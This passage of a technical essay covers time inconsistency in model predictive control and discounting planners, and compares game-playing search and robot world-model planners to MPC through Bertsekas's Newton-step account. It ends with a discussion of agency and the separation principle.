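Omitting a penalty from the reward can do more damage here than when tracking a setpoint. Suppose each move to B causes wear that should subtract 3 from the reward, but the designer leaves it out. The cycling controller averages 2 on the stated reward but only 0.5 once wear is included, which is worse than the 1 it would average by staying at A. The average-performance theorem still holds, because it concerns only the stated reward.

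An engineer who chose A as the setpoint would have avoided this loss, perhaps without thinking about wear. A tracking controller penalises any departure from A, whatever else its cost function omits. A setpoint can reflect knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as what the equipment tolerates and what operators will accept. When designers replace the setpoint with a reward, they have to state that knowledge as penalties or limits.

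## Why does a planner that re-optimises abandon its own plans?

With a horizon of 3 and no terminal cost, the controller of the doubling number abandons its plan at the second step, even if its model is exact and nothing disturbs x. Starting from x = 1, it plans the inputs −1.5, −0.5 and 0, but it applies −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375:

| Step | x in the first plan | Actual x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
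| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 |

The last input can't reduce the cost within the horizon, so every plan ends by leaving x uncontrolled. Each new search moves that end one step later. At x = 0.5, the rest of the old plan is still the best for the two steps it covers, with a cost of 0.75 against 0.94 for the new plan. Over three steps, the old plan's cost is 1.75 and the new plan's is 1.

A planner is *time inconsistent* if it departs from its earlier plan without learning anything new. Here the inconsistency is useful. If the controller carried out all three inputs before planning again, x would return to 1 after three steps, and the same cycle would repeat forever at a cost of 4 each time. By abandoning every plan, the controller brings x to zero at a total cost of 4.333.

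### When the new plan matches the old one

By the principle of optimality, a second search should return the rest of the old plan. This result holds only if the model is correct, preferences stay consistent over time, and the planner uses either a fixed end date or an exact terminal value.

If the doubling number's task ends after three steps, the controller at x = 0.5 plans only the two remaining steps and chooses inputs of −0.5 and 0, as before. With a moving window and the exact terminal cost of 4.236x², it plans states of 0.382, 0.146 and 0.056, and the actual states match. A terminal cost of 4x² gives a close match, with planned states of 0.382, 0.147 and 0.059 and actual states of 0.382, 0.146 and 0.056.

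A planner can change its inputs in response to new information without being inconsistent. If a bump leaves x at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the controller with a horizon of 3 applies −0.9 instead of the scheduled −0.5. The first plan's rule for that step was to apply −x, which gives −0.6 at the new state. So the bump accounts for 0.1 of the change, and the moving window accounts for the other 0.3.

### A prize that is always worth waiting for

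A moving window can also make a planner postpone a reward forever. Suppose a prize is worth 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and so on, and the planner can collect it only once. The planner's window covers the current step and the next two. At step 1, it plans to collect the prize at step 3, when it will be worth 3. At step 2, the window extends to step 4, so it plans to collect 4 then. The window moves forward at every step, so the planner keeps postponing and never collects the prize. The same happens with a window of a hundred steps. The machine in the previous section that always planned to make its profitable move last had the same problem.

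A planner with a two-step window can wait forever even if the prize has a limited value. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use a prize worth 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on, never reaching 1. The planner keeps waiting even when another step adds almost nothing. They note that game programs that search to a fixed depth also have a moving window, but that serious failures of this kind seem rare, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in this way.

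The planner keeps postponing partly because the problem has no end date and no discounting. Under those conditions, even a planner with unlimited foresight has no best time to collect the growing prize, because waiting one more step always increases it. If step 10 is the last, the planning window eventually reaches it and the planner collects a prize of 10.

Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, identify conditions under which a moving window does no such harm. In their example, an investor who can sell an asset at any time looks two periods ahead. The first period is mildly favourable, the second is bad and the third is very good. The investor initially plans to sell after one period, but by then the window includes the third period, so the investor keeps the asset. Selling as planned would have scored 0.19, whereas keeping the asset scores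 −2.49 over the original two periods but 0.47 over all three.

They call such decisions *dependable*, meaning the revised plans turn out at least as well as the original, judged over the whole period. Their proof requires a final date, a consistent way of scoring outcomes up to the horizon, and the freedom to quit at the horizon. The final date matters because, in the growing-prize example, a planner without one keeps revising its plan in favour of a larger prize and never collects any.

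### A task that is always better next step

Suppose a task gives a reward of −6 when the planner does it and 8 one step later. The planner's horizon covers the whole future, but it halves the value of everything after the present step. Doing the task now is worth −6 + 4 = −2. Doing it next step is worth half of −6 + 8, which is 1, so the planner schedules it for the next step. When that step arrives, the planner makes the same calculation and postpones the task again.

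A planner that halves values again at every further step would also refuse to do the task now, but it wouldn't plan to do it later. Doing the task would be worth −2 now and −1 at the next step, so the best plan would be to leave it undone.

The deferring planner abandons its plan because the next step becomes the present. Lattimore and Hutter cite a well-known example in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, can produce this reversal. If the multiple is 1 per day, the $110 and the $100 are worth $3.44 and $3.23 at first, but $55 and $100 a month later.

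### Which discount functions are consistent?

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a planner is time consistent in every environment exactly when the relative weights it gives to future dates never change. The table compares the weights that several planners give to rewards at steps 3 and 4, first from step 1 and then from step 3:

| Weighting | Seen from step 1 | Seen from step 3 | Same ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
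| Three-step moving window | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | No |
| Everything after the present halved | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 | No |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + delay) | 1/3 and 1/4 | 1 and 1/2 | No |
| Fixed end at step 10 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Geometric, 0.9 per step | 0.81 and 0.729 | 1 and 0.9 | Yes |

If all the weights are multiplied by the same positive factor, the total value of every plan is multiplied by that factor too, so the ranking of plans stays the same. Conversely, if the ratio between two weights changes, there are two rewards whose sizes make the planner reverse its preference. For example, before step 3, the planner that halves the future plans to wait for 15 at step 4 rather than take 10 at step 3, because it values the 15 at 7.5 and the 10 at 5. At step 3, it still values the 15 at 7.5 but now values the 10 at its full 10, so it takes the 10.

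Suppose the weight w(n) depends only on the delay, n. As time passes, a delay of n + 1 becomes a delay of n, so for the planner to keep its plans, the ratio w(n + 1)/w(n) must be the same for every n. This leaves only geometric discounting, w(n) = γⁿ, also called exponential discounting. Strotz (1955) proved this in continuous time in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* and called it the "harmony case". In a footnote, he treated a moving horizon as a discount function that falls to zero at a certain distance, so the growing prize and the deferred task are examples of the same fault.

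A planner can stick to its plans and still be short-sighted. Marcus Hutter observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) that a planner that discounts geometrically also has an effective horizon, beyond which rewards hardly count, and that for every such horizon some task needs a longer one. With γ = 0.85, the planner collects the growing prize when it is worth 6, because waiting one more step for 7 would be worth only 5.95.

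The weights can instead depend on the planner's age. For example, a reward at step t might have weight 1/t². At step 10, a reward 10 steps away then counts a quarter as much as an immediate one, while at step 100 a reward must be 100 steps away to be discounted that much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes such power discounting as time consistent, with a growing effective horizon.

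Small departures from consistency usually matter little. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured with the first planner's weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the weightings used at successive steps. Rounding errors are therefore harmless, and so is cutting off a geometric planner's horizon far enough ahead. With γ = 0.9 and a window of 50 steps, the omitted weights are only 0.5% of the total. But small differences can add up over many steps, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss nearly reaches the bound.

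### Naive, committed and sophisticated planners

Strotz's paper concerns a consumer who has to spread a fixed stock over time. Suppose she has 100 units for three periods, her utility in each period is the logarithm of her consumption, and she gives utility in every later period half the weight of utility in the present. Her best plan is to consume 50, 25 and 25. In the second period she has 50 left and again gives the future half weight, so she consumes 33.3 instead of the planned 25 and leaves 16.7 for the third.

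A *naive* planner doesn't foresee that it will abandon its plan, and makes a new one each time. Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift and describes two alternatives for someone who does foresee it.

The first is *precommitment*, in which the planner removes its own later options or attaches a penalty to them. The consumer would give up 2.9 of her first 50 units to hold her later self to equal shares. Strotz's examples include Christmas savings clubs with low returns, and his own choice to be paid his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the faster payments. He thinks such arrangements are rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

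The second is *consistent planning*, in which a *sophisticated* planner considers only plans that its later selves will carry out and chooses the best of them. Strotz's method for finding this plan replaces the true discount function with a geometric one with the same rate at the present moment. Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that this was wrong. Strotz's calculation holds the later path fixed when today's consumption changes. Pollak instead works backwards from the last period, finding what each later self would do with whatever stock it receives. Encarnacion writes in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* that Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

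The results for the consumer are as follows, with Strotz's rule adapted to separate periods by halving values again at every step:

| Planner | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Committed | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Sophisticated, Pollak's method | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Strotz's rule | 57.1 | 28.6 | 14.3 |

Her later self would carry out the plan from Strotz's rule, but by her first-period preferences it is worse than Pollak's.

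The naive and sophisticated rows are identical because, with logarithmic utility, the share the consumer saves doesn't depend on how she expects her later self to divide the savings. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits this observation to Pollak and notes that one unchanging utility function can account for the resulting consumption. Here, that function has fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three periods. The consumer still changes her plans, but she consumes the same amounts as a consistent planner with those weights. With other utility functions, naive and sophisticated consumers generally behave differently.

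### Risks that look smaller from a distance

A planner with a fixed end date and no discounting can still reverse its plans if it judges risk by the total remaining cost. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes judging risk this way as prevalent among practitioners.

Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of finding its road blocked. An open road costs nothing. If the road is blocked, the robot can take a detour, which costs 10, or a bridge, which costs 1 but has a 40% chance of collapsing, at a cost of 100. The designer wants to ignore rare disasters, so the robot scores each plan by the lowest cost that the plan has at most a 10% chance of exceeding.

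Before the robot sets out, the chance of a collapse is only 8%, because there is a 20% chance that the road is blocked and a 40% chance that the bridge collapses if the robot then uses it. The bridge plan scores 1 and the detour plan 10, where lower is better, so the robot plans to use the bridge if the road is blocked. When it finds the road blocked, the chance of a collapse rises to 40% and the bridge's score to 100, so it takes the detour. Learning that the road was blocked doesn't explain the reversal, because the plan was already meant for a blocked road.

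A *time-consistent* risk measure rules this out. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) defines a risk measure as time-consistent if a plan that will look less risky than another at a later time, with identical costs until then, must also look less risky now. Designers can build such a measure by working backwards one stage at a time. They first score the choice at the blocked road, which gives 10 for the detour and 100 for the bridge, then use those scores as the costs when scoring the stage before. The robot then plans the detour from the start.

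*A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) cites a proof that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this stage-by-stage form. This form also makes dynamic programming possible again. But the designer gives up a simple target, the cost that the whole trip has at most a 10% chance of exceeding, and the bridge was the better plan by that target.

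A planner with a moving window can abandon its plan even when it uses a consistent measure. Cohen and Elliott's investor uses such a measure, and abandons the plan only because a new period enters the window.

### When other people anticipate the plan

A government can have fixed goals, a correct model and unlimited foresight and still want to abandon its best plan. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) attribute this to people acting on what they expect the government to do later.

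One of their examples is a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. If people believed the government would never build flood defences, they wouldn't live there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build houses there, and the government then builds the defences.

Their main example is inflation. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is 5 plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and that society's loss is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment. Whatever people expect, the government's best choice once expectations have formed is 2% inflation:

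| | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect 0%, and the government keeps to it | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| People expect 0%, and the government re-optimises | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| People expect the government to re-optimise | 2% | 5% | 24 |

The government would like to promise 0% inflation and then deliver 2%. People who understand this expect 2% from the start, so the inflation doesn't reduce unemployment, which stays at 5%.

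Kydland and Prescott call the re-optimised policy "consistent" because it is the best choice at each moment, given that later choices will be made the same way. The best plan is inconsistent because the government will later want to abandon it. In a two-period version, people's first choice depends on the policy they expect in the second period. When that period arrives, they have already made that choice, so a government that optimises again ignores how expectations of its policy affected it. The two policies coincide only if expectations don't affect the first choice, or if that choice doesn't affect society's objective.

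In control terms, x' = f(x, u) is the wrong form of model, because the next state depends on inputs that the controller hasn't yet applied. Fixing an end date doesn't help, and neither does working backwards from it, which produces the policy with the loss of 24. The problem also doesn't depend on conflicting interests, since it arises even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

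Planning again with an updated model can make matters worse. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used optimal control to choose an investment tax credit, assuming that firms' behaviour would stay the same. Firms adapted to the new policy, economists refitted the model, and the government re-optimised. In one case, performance improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was worse than with no active policy. In another, the process never settled, and the fluctuations grew with every round. The simulations used plausible numbers rather than a tested model of an economy, so they don't show how often this happens.

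### What the remedies cost

No single remedy works in every case, as the doubling number with a horizon of 3, the growing prize and the deferred task show:

| | Doubling number | Growing prize | Deferred task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan again at every step | x approaches 0 | Never collects | Never does it |
| Carry out each plan in full | x keeps returning to 1 | Collects 3 | Does it one step late |
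| Fix the end at step 10 | Follows the plan, then lets x go | Collects 10 | Never does it |
| Plan around later selves | x approaches 0 slightly faster | Collects 1, 2 or 3 | Never does it |

A fixed end date gives a *shrinking horizon*, in which each search covers one step fewer than the last. This suits a rocket landing or a batch of chemicals, but not a refinery that runs for years. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer has to know the planner's lifetime in advance. The planner also ignores everything after the end date, so the doubling number begins to grow again in the last steps. The deferred task still doesn't get done, because the planner's preference for the present doesn't depend on the end date.

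An exact terminal value removes the effect of the window even when the problem has no end date, but finding it usually requires solving the infinite-horizon problem first. An approximate value is often enough, as it was with the terminal cost of 4x². Without discounting or an end date, however, the growing prize has no finite terminal value to use. A terminal value also can't correct inconsistent discounting within the plan.

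*Equilibrium planning* is the general form of the sophisticated strategy. It treats each later self as another player in a game and looks for a policy that no self would want to change alone. For the growing prize, one such policy is to collect at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on. At step 3 the planner knows that its next chance to collect lies outside its window, so it collects immediately. Collecting every third step from step 1 or step 2 is also an equilibrium, so the planner has to choose among these policies. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under their assumptions, but they consider its non-uniqueness a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that the game needs a stricter solution concept.

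This approach improves control of the doubling number. If a controller still counts only three steps but assumes that it will apply −1.611x at later steps, its best choice now is also −1.611x. Its total cost is within 0.01% of the optimum, whereas ordinary replanning exceeds the optimum by 2.3%. However, finding this policy requires the long calculation that the short window was meant to avoid, because the planner has to work out what it will do later. Cohen and Elliott note that tomorrow's choice depends on tomorrow's horizon, which is one step further away, so the calculation keeps extending into the future.

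Equilibrium planning still leaves the deferred task undone, because doing it now is worth −2 to every self and waiting is never worth less than 0. The only change is that the sophisticated planner no longer wrongly expects to do the task at the next step.

Commitment solves this case. Doing the task at the next step is worth 1 to the present planner, so it should be willing to accept a loss of up to 1 to bind its next self to doing it. Commitment also solves the problem of a government that wants to promise low inflation. Kydland and Prescott suggest that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, when people have adapted to them.

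The drawback of commitment is that the planner can't use what it learns. A government bound to a plan for two years, for example, can't respond to a sudden recession. Kydland and Prescott would allow quick changes to the rules in emergencies. This restores some flexibility, but it also gives people a reason to expect exceptions.

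## Are chess programs and robots with learned models the same kind of system?

A chess program, like an MPC controller, usually can't plan to the end of its task. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searches a limited number of moves ahead and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Bertsekas argues that this is the same design as MPC with a terminal cost. He divides the design into *offline training*, which prepares the evaluation before play, and *online play*, which searches from the current state and carries out only the first move of the plan. His other example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the 1990s.

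| | MPC | AlphaZero | TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Condition of the plant | Chess position | Backgammon position and dice roll |
| Input | Valve or motor setting | Move | Move |
| Model | Equations of the plant | Rules and the opponent's replies | Rules, dice and the opponent's replies |
| Lookahead | The horizon | Long, but leaves out many lines of play | One or two moves, then simulated play |
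| Value at the end | Terminal cost | Neural network | Neural network |

AlphaZero's training also produces a player that can choose a move instantly, without searching, but the program doesn't play those moves directly because they are too inaccurate. Bertsekas reports that AlphaZero plays much better with search, though he gives no match scores.

The main difference he concedes is that AlphaZero plans against an opponent that is trying to beat it, while a refinery's controller has no opponent. He writes that the design would be closer to MPC if AlphaZero played a known opponent whose every move it could predict. Games also have fixed rules, whereas a plant can change while the controller is running.

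### Lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas explains the benefit of search with a system of the same form as the doubling number, x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u². Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and estimates the cost after that step as px². The true value is 4.236x².

| Estimate | Input | Actual total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1x² | −x | infinite |
| 1.1x² | −1.05x | 22.6x² |
| 2x² | −1.33x | 5x² |
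| 3x² | −1.5x | 4.333x² |
| 4x² | −1.6x | 4.238x² |
| 10x² | −1.82x | 4.453x² |

When the estimate is close to the true value, the excess cost shrinks much faster than the error in the estimate. Bertsekas shows that this happens because the cost of the controller's policy is exactly the result of one step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent.

For the doubling number, Bellman's equation reduces to P = R(P), where R(P) = 1 + 4P/(1 + P). Take the estimate 3x²:

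1. The controller chooses u = −1.5x. If it applies this rule once and the cost beyond is Px², the total is (3.25 + 0.25P)x². As a function of P, the bracket is a straight line.
2. Every other rule of the form u = −kx has its own line, and R(P) is the lowest of all these lines at each P. At P = 3 the lowest line is 3.25 + 0.25P, so this line touches the curve there. It is the tangent.
3. If the controller follows the rule forever, the cost beyond the first step is the cost of the same rule, so P = 3.25 + 0.25P. The solution is P = 4.333.

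Newton's method, starting from a guess of 3, would draw the same tangent and get the same answer.

The tangent also shows where the method fails. For the estimate 1x², the rule is u = −x and the line is 2 + P. The equation P = 2 + P has no solution because the policy holds x in place and incurs the same cost at every step forever. For estimates below 1x², x grows and the solution is negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares. Estimates above 1x² all give a stable policy. In systems with more state variables, the boundary of this stable region is harder to describe.

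Looking further ahead makes the safe region larger. Each additional step of lookahead applies R once to the estimate before the Newton step. With one step of lookahead, an estimate of 1x² gives a policy that never converges. A second step first changes the estimate to 3x², and the resulting policy has a cost of 4.333x². Bertsekas concludes that if a neural network is too small to represent a value inside the safe region, more training data won't fix a controller that looks one step ahead. The designer needs a larger network or a longer search.

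Only the first step of the search acts as the Newton step, so Bertsekas recommends computing it precisely and simplifying the later ones. In the doubling example, a value estimate that is 10% too low raises the total cost by 0.17%, while an applied input that is 10% too weak raises it by 4.6%. When disturbances are random, the planner can treat the first as random and replace the later ones with typical values, which greatly reduces the number of branches. Bertsekas warns against saving time by discarding options at the first step, which game programs often do.

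An old value estimate can also remain useful after the system changes. Suppose x begins to triple at each step instead of doubling, which makes the stored policy unstable. A controller that looks one step ahead with the corrected model and the old estimate of 4.236x² applies −2.43x. This brings x to zero at a cost 13% above the new optimum. To do this, the controller must first estimate the corrected model from measurements.

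The theory is less secure for games. R bends only downwards because it is the minimum of many straight lines. When an opponent picks the worst reply, the corresponding curve is the minimum of several maxima, so it can bend either way. Bertsekas acknowledges that this complicates the convergence of Newton's method.

### Using an existing policy as the estimate

In *rollout*, the value estimate is the cost of following some existing policy from then on. (In sampling planners, it means any single run through the model.) Tesauro coined the term for backgammon, where his program played out many simulated games from the current position and averaged the scores. According to Bertsekas, rollout made TD-Gammon much stronger and replaced a long search, which is impractical in backgammon because every dice roll adds branches.

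Suppose an engineer already controls the doubling number with the weak rule u = −1.1x, which costs 11.63x². A controller that looks one step ahead and estimates the remaining cost as 11.63x² applies u = −1.84x instead. This lowers the cost to 4.50x² and cuts the excess over the optimum from 175% to 6%. Repeating the lookahead with 4.50x² as the estimate lowers the cost to 4.238x².

Rollout also avoids the unsafe region. If the existing policy has a finite cost from every state, so does the rollout policy, regardless of lookahead length. However, finding the existing policy's cost may take a long simulation for every candidate input. A program can shorten the simulation and end it with a trained estimate, as TD-Gammon does.

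### One more move of lookahead in chess

If lookahead is a Newton step, adding an exact first step to a chess engine should improve it, even if the engine already searches deeply. Gundawar and colleagues tested this with the chess program described earlier, which tries every legal move and uses two unmodified engines. The *nominal opponent* predicts the reply to each move, and the *position evaluator* scores the resulting position.

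Because the nominal opponent has a fixed reply to every move, the two-player game becomes a control problem with a single decision-maker. The next position depends only on the current position and the program's own move, as in x' = f(x, u), where the model f includes the opponent's reply.

They built the program from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, and played it against Stockfish. They did the same with the free version of another engine, Komodo Dragon. In some matches the program could predict the opponent's replies exactly. In others the opponent was a separate copy of the engine, which sometimes chose a different move. The program's score comes first:

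| Time limit | Stockfish, exact prediction | Stockfish, separate copy | Komodo Dragon, exact prediction | Komodo Dragon, separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 | 8.5–1.5 | 7–3 |
| 2 s | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 | 6.5–3.5 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 5 s | 5–5 | 10–10 | 6.5–3.5 | 6–4 |

The program lost none of these games, so a score of 7.5–2.5 means five wins and five draws, and 5.5–4.5 means one win and nine draws. It won no games against Stockfish at five seconds, which is unsurprising because Stockfish plays almost perfectly at that speed. Most matches had only ten games, so small differences between the scores mean little. When it could predict Stockfish's replies, a version that looked two moves ahead won all six of its games against Stockfish at half a second.

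If the nominal opponent is too weak, the program may leave its queen where the real opponent can take it, because it doesn't predict the capture. This is another case of a planner exploiting an error in its model. Gundawar and colleagues therefore recommend a nominal opponent at least as strong as the real one. Even with strong engines, they saw rare mistakes, which they attribute to considering one reply instead of all of them. Their "fortified" version plays the move the evaluator would have played if the evaluator scores it higher than the chosen move. When the program predicted Stockfish's replies exactly, this raised its score against Stockfish at five seconds from 5–5 to 5.5–4.5, a gain of half a point over ten games.

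They also tried leaving out the nominal opponent and scoring the position after each legal move from the other side's point of view. At half a second, this version beat Stockfish 6.5–3.5, while the full program beat a separate copy of Stockfish 8–2.

The players didn't have equal computing power in these matches. The opponent had only as much as the program used to evaluate one legal move. With 30 legal moves, the program makes about 60 engine calls per turn. Gundawar and colleagues argue that a slightly deeper search can't explain the results, since strong engines already search to a depth of more than 20. They suspect that the benefit comes from considering every legal move at the first step, as recommended in the Newton account. However, they report no match against an engine with 60 times as much computing power, so the extra computing power could still explain the results.

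### Robots that plan toward a photograph

AlphaZero is given the exact rules of chess and learns the value of positions. A robot handling a cup has no such rules, so it may have to learn the model too. TD-MPC2 (Hansen and colleagues, 2024) learns both a model and a value function. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining learned dynamics, value learning and a planner similar to the cross-entropy method. TD-MPC2 therefore has all the parts of Bertsekas's design. Two newer systems learn a model but no value function.

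The first is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues (2025) present in *V-JEPA 2*. A photograph of the desired result specifies its goal. One network, trained on internet video, converts camera images into numerical features. A second network, trained on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, predicts how a movement of the arm will change those features. The system scores each plan by the difference between the predicted features and those of the photograph, with smaller differences being better.

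The planner uses the cross-entropy method with 800 samples in each of ten rounds and a horizon of one step. It takes 16 seconds to choose an action on one graphics card. The robot carries out the action, takes a new picture and searches again. In one test, the movement with the lowest predicted cost was about half as long as the correct one. Searching again after each action compensates for such errors, and in three reaching tests the arm came within 4 cm of its target.

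Assran and colleagues compared the system with Octo, a network that outputs actions directly after learning to imitate demonstrations. The success rates are averages over two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
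| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the robot had two extra photographs, one showing the object in its grip and one showing it near its destination. It pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. A robot with a horizon of one can choose only movements that immediately make the scene look more like the goal, so it has the same difficulty as the robot behind the wall, which first has to move away from its target. People therefore supplied most of the long-range plan by choosing the photographs.

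The successor, RoboJEPA, plans further ahead and does without the extra photographs. On a real arm, the planner has a horizon of five steps and draws 4,096 samples in each round. It runs 15 rounds for the first plan and ten for each later one, which begins from a warm start. The robot carries out two actions before planning again. Zholus and colleagues spread the work over many graphics processors, so that a plan takes several seconds even with their largest model. They kept the planner's settings fixed and changed the size of the model that predicts the features:

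| Parameters in the model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Each model had about 30 attempts at each task, so the fall from 31% to 27% in the last column is a difference of roughly one attempt. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while larger ones kept it closed and could recover from a bad approach.

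Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, which takes written instructions and outputs actions without planning. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, but in only 5% of grasps and none of the lifts. They suspect that its training data contained few instructions to "lift". The two systems differ in training, goals and controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

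### How much comes from search?

Bertsekas considers online search the main source of performance and offline training secondary. The best evidence for this comes from chess. The network of Ruoss and colleagues plays at grandmaster level without explicit search, so that level of play came from offline training. When Gundawar and colleagues added the simpler form of lookahead, without a nominal opponent, the resulting player beat the 136-million-parameter network 7–3 and the 270-million-parameter one 7.5–2.5. These are small matches, and Stockfish played the openings and endgames, but they show that a strong learned player can gain from a little search.

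Researchers cannot measure how much search contributes to the two robots' performance by switching it off, because the robots have no learned policy that could choose actions without it. The experiments do measure the model's contribution. With RoboJEPA's search held fixed, enlarging the model from 22 million to 8 billion parameters raised the average success rate over the three tasks from 16% to 48%.

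The choice of model also affects how much search a robot can do before each action. Assran and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to plan with Cosmos, a video-generation model, and each action took four minutes even with only 80 samples per round. The robot succeeded in 80% of reaching tasks but never in pick-and-place. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at pick-and-place in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. Its advantage reflects both better predictions and ten times as many samples. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study that attributes the success of such planners to predicting the effects of actions as features instead of pixels.

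A longer search helps only if the model remains accurate that far ahead. In simulation, Zholus and colleagues had a robot plan five steps ahead, with a kitchen appliance between its gripper and the target. Models trained mainly to predict two steps ahead did not improve reliably with size, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. After training to predict ten steps ahead, larger models did better, but those below 300 million parameters still tended to leave the gripper stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. The ten-step training also used sharper images, so the longer predictions may not account for all of the improvement.

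The humanoid experiments of Byravan and colleagues, described earlier, come closest to a full comparison. Search without a learned policy scored very low at walking forward. Adding search to a learned policy raised the score by about a fifth when the model was learned, but lowered it when the model was perfect. Most of the performance therefore came from offline learning, and search didn't consistently help.

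RoboJEPA still samples its candidate actions without a learned policy. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside the model and using it to start the search, which would reduce planning time. The robot could then also act with the planner switched off, so researchers could measure what the search adds.

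## What kind of planning agent does such a controller describe?

Each part of an MPC controller corresponds to something that people usually attribute to an agent. For the doubling number at x = 1, with a horizon of 3, the parts match up as follows:

| Part of an agent | Part of the controller | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the present | State estimate | x = 1 |
| Belief about how the world works | Model | x' = 2x + u |
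| Goal | Cost | x² + u² per step |
| Plan | Input sequence | −1.5, −0.5, 0 |
| Action | First input | −1.5 |

The controller differs most from a human planner in how long it keeps a plan. People who form an intention usually keep it for a while, whereas the controller makes a new plan at every step.

Alex Flint's essay *feedback is central to agency* describes an agent as a device that steers the system around it toward a target in a wide variety of environments. A car that follows a fixed list of turns doesn't qualify, because it fails if another car gets in its way. A thermostat adapts by reacting to its sensor. Flint calls MPC a *two-level adaptive system* because it has one feedback process inside another. In the inner process, the search turns a rough plan into a good one. In the outer process, the car moves, observes the traffic and searches again.

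### Where the beliefs come from

This design separates perception, which works out where the other cars are, from planning, which decides what to do about them. Flint points out that a car could instead store its raw sensor data and search over pairs of possible explanations and plans. With 1,000 explanations and 1,000 plans, it would have a million pairs to score. It would also have to keep all its old data and repeat the same perceptual calculations many times.

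If we divide an agent into perception and planning, one search finds an explanation and passes only that to a second search, which finds a plan. Flint therefore considers beliefs a by-product of this division, and finds it remarkable that the division seems to work in general.

The division saves the most work if perception passes on a single best estimate. Control theory can specify when that is enough.

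### When one estimate is enough

Under the *separation principle*, the best input depends on past measurements only through the estimate of the state. In the strongest case, *certainty equivalence*, the controller can put the estimate into the formula it would use if it knew the state exactly. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) describes the classical case in which both hold, a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian (normally distributed) noise.

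To see why, add a random push with variance 1 to the doubling number at every step, and let the sensor's error also have variance 1. Suppose the controller's estimate of x is m, with an error variance of s. Apart from terms that the input can't change, the expected cost is

u² + 4.236[(2m + u)² + 4s + 1]

The uncertainty s adds the same amount for every u, so the best input is −1.618m. The future uncertainty doesn't depend on u either. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator for such systems, turns an error variance of s into 4s + 1 before the next reading and (4s + 1)/(4s + 2) after it. The variance after each reading settles at 0.809.

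Derpich and Yüksel note that separation still holds without Gaussian noise if the system and sensor are linear, although the estimate is then harder to compute. Limits on states and inputs matter more. They are the usual reason for choosing MPC, and according to *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023), the traditional theorem doesn't apply to systems that have them. For example, a robot whose best estimate puts it 10 cm from a wall shouldn't move 9 cm toward the wall if the estimate could be wrong by 5 cm.

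A weaker form of separation holds more widely. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) states it for an estimate that is the whole probability distribution over states, given everything the controller has observed. This supports Flint's division, but the belief is much larger. Separation also depends on what each controller knows. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, two controllers with different information share a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost. Nonlinear rules do better than any linear ones, and nobody has found the best rules.

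Even with the whole distribution, the planner must account for how its actions may change what it will learn through perception.

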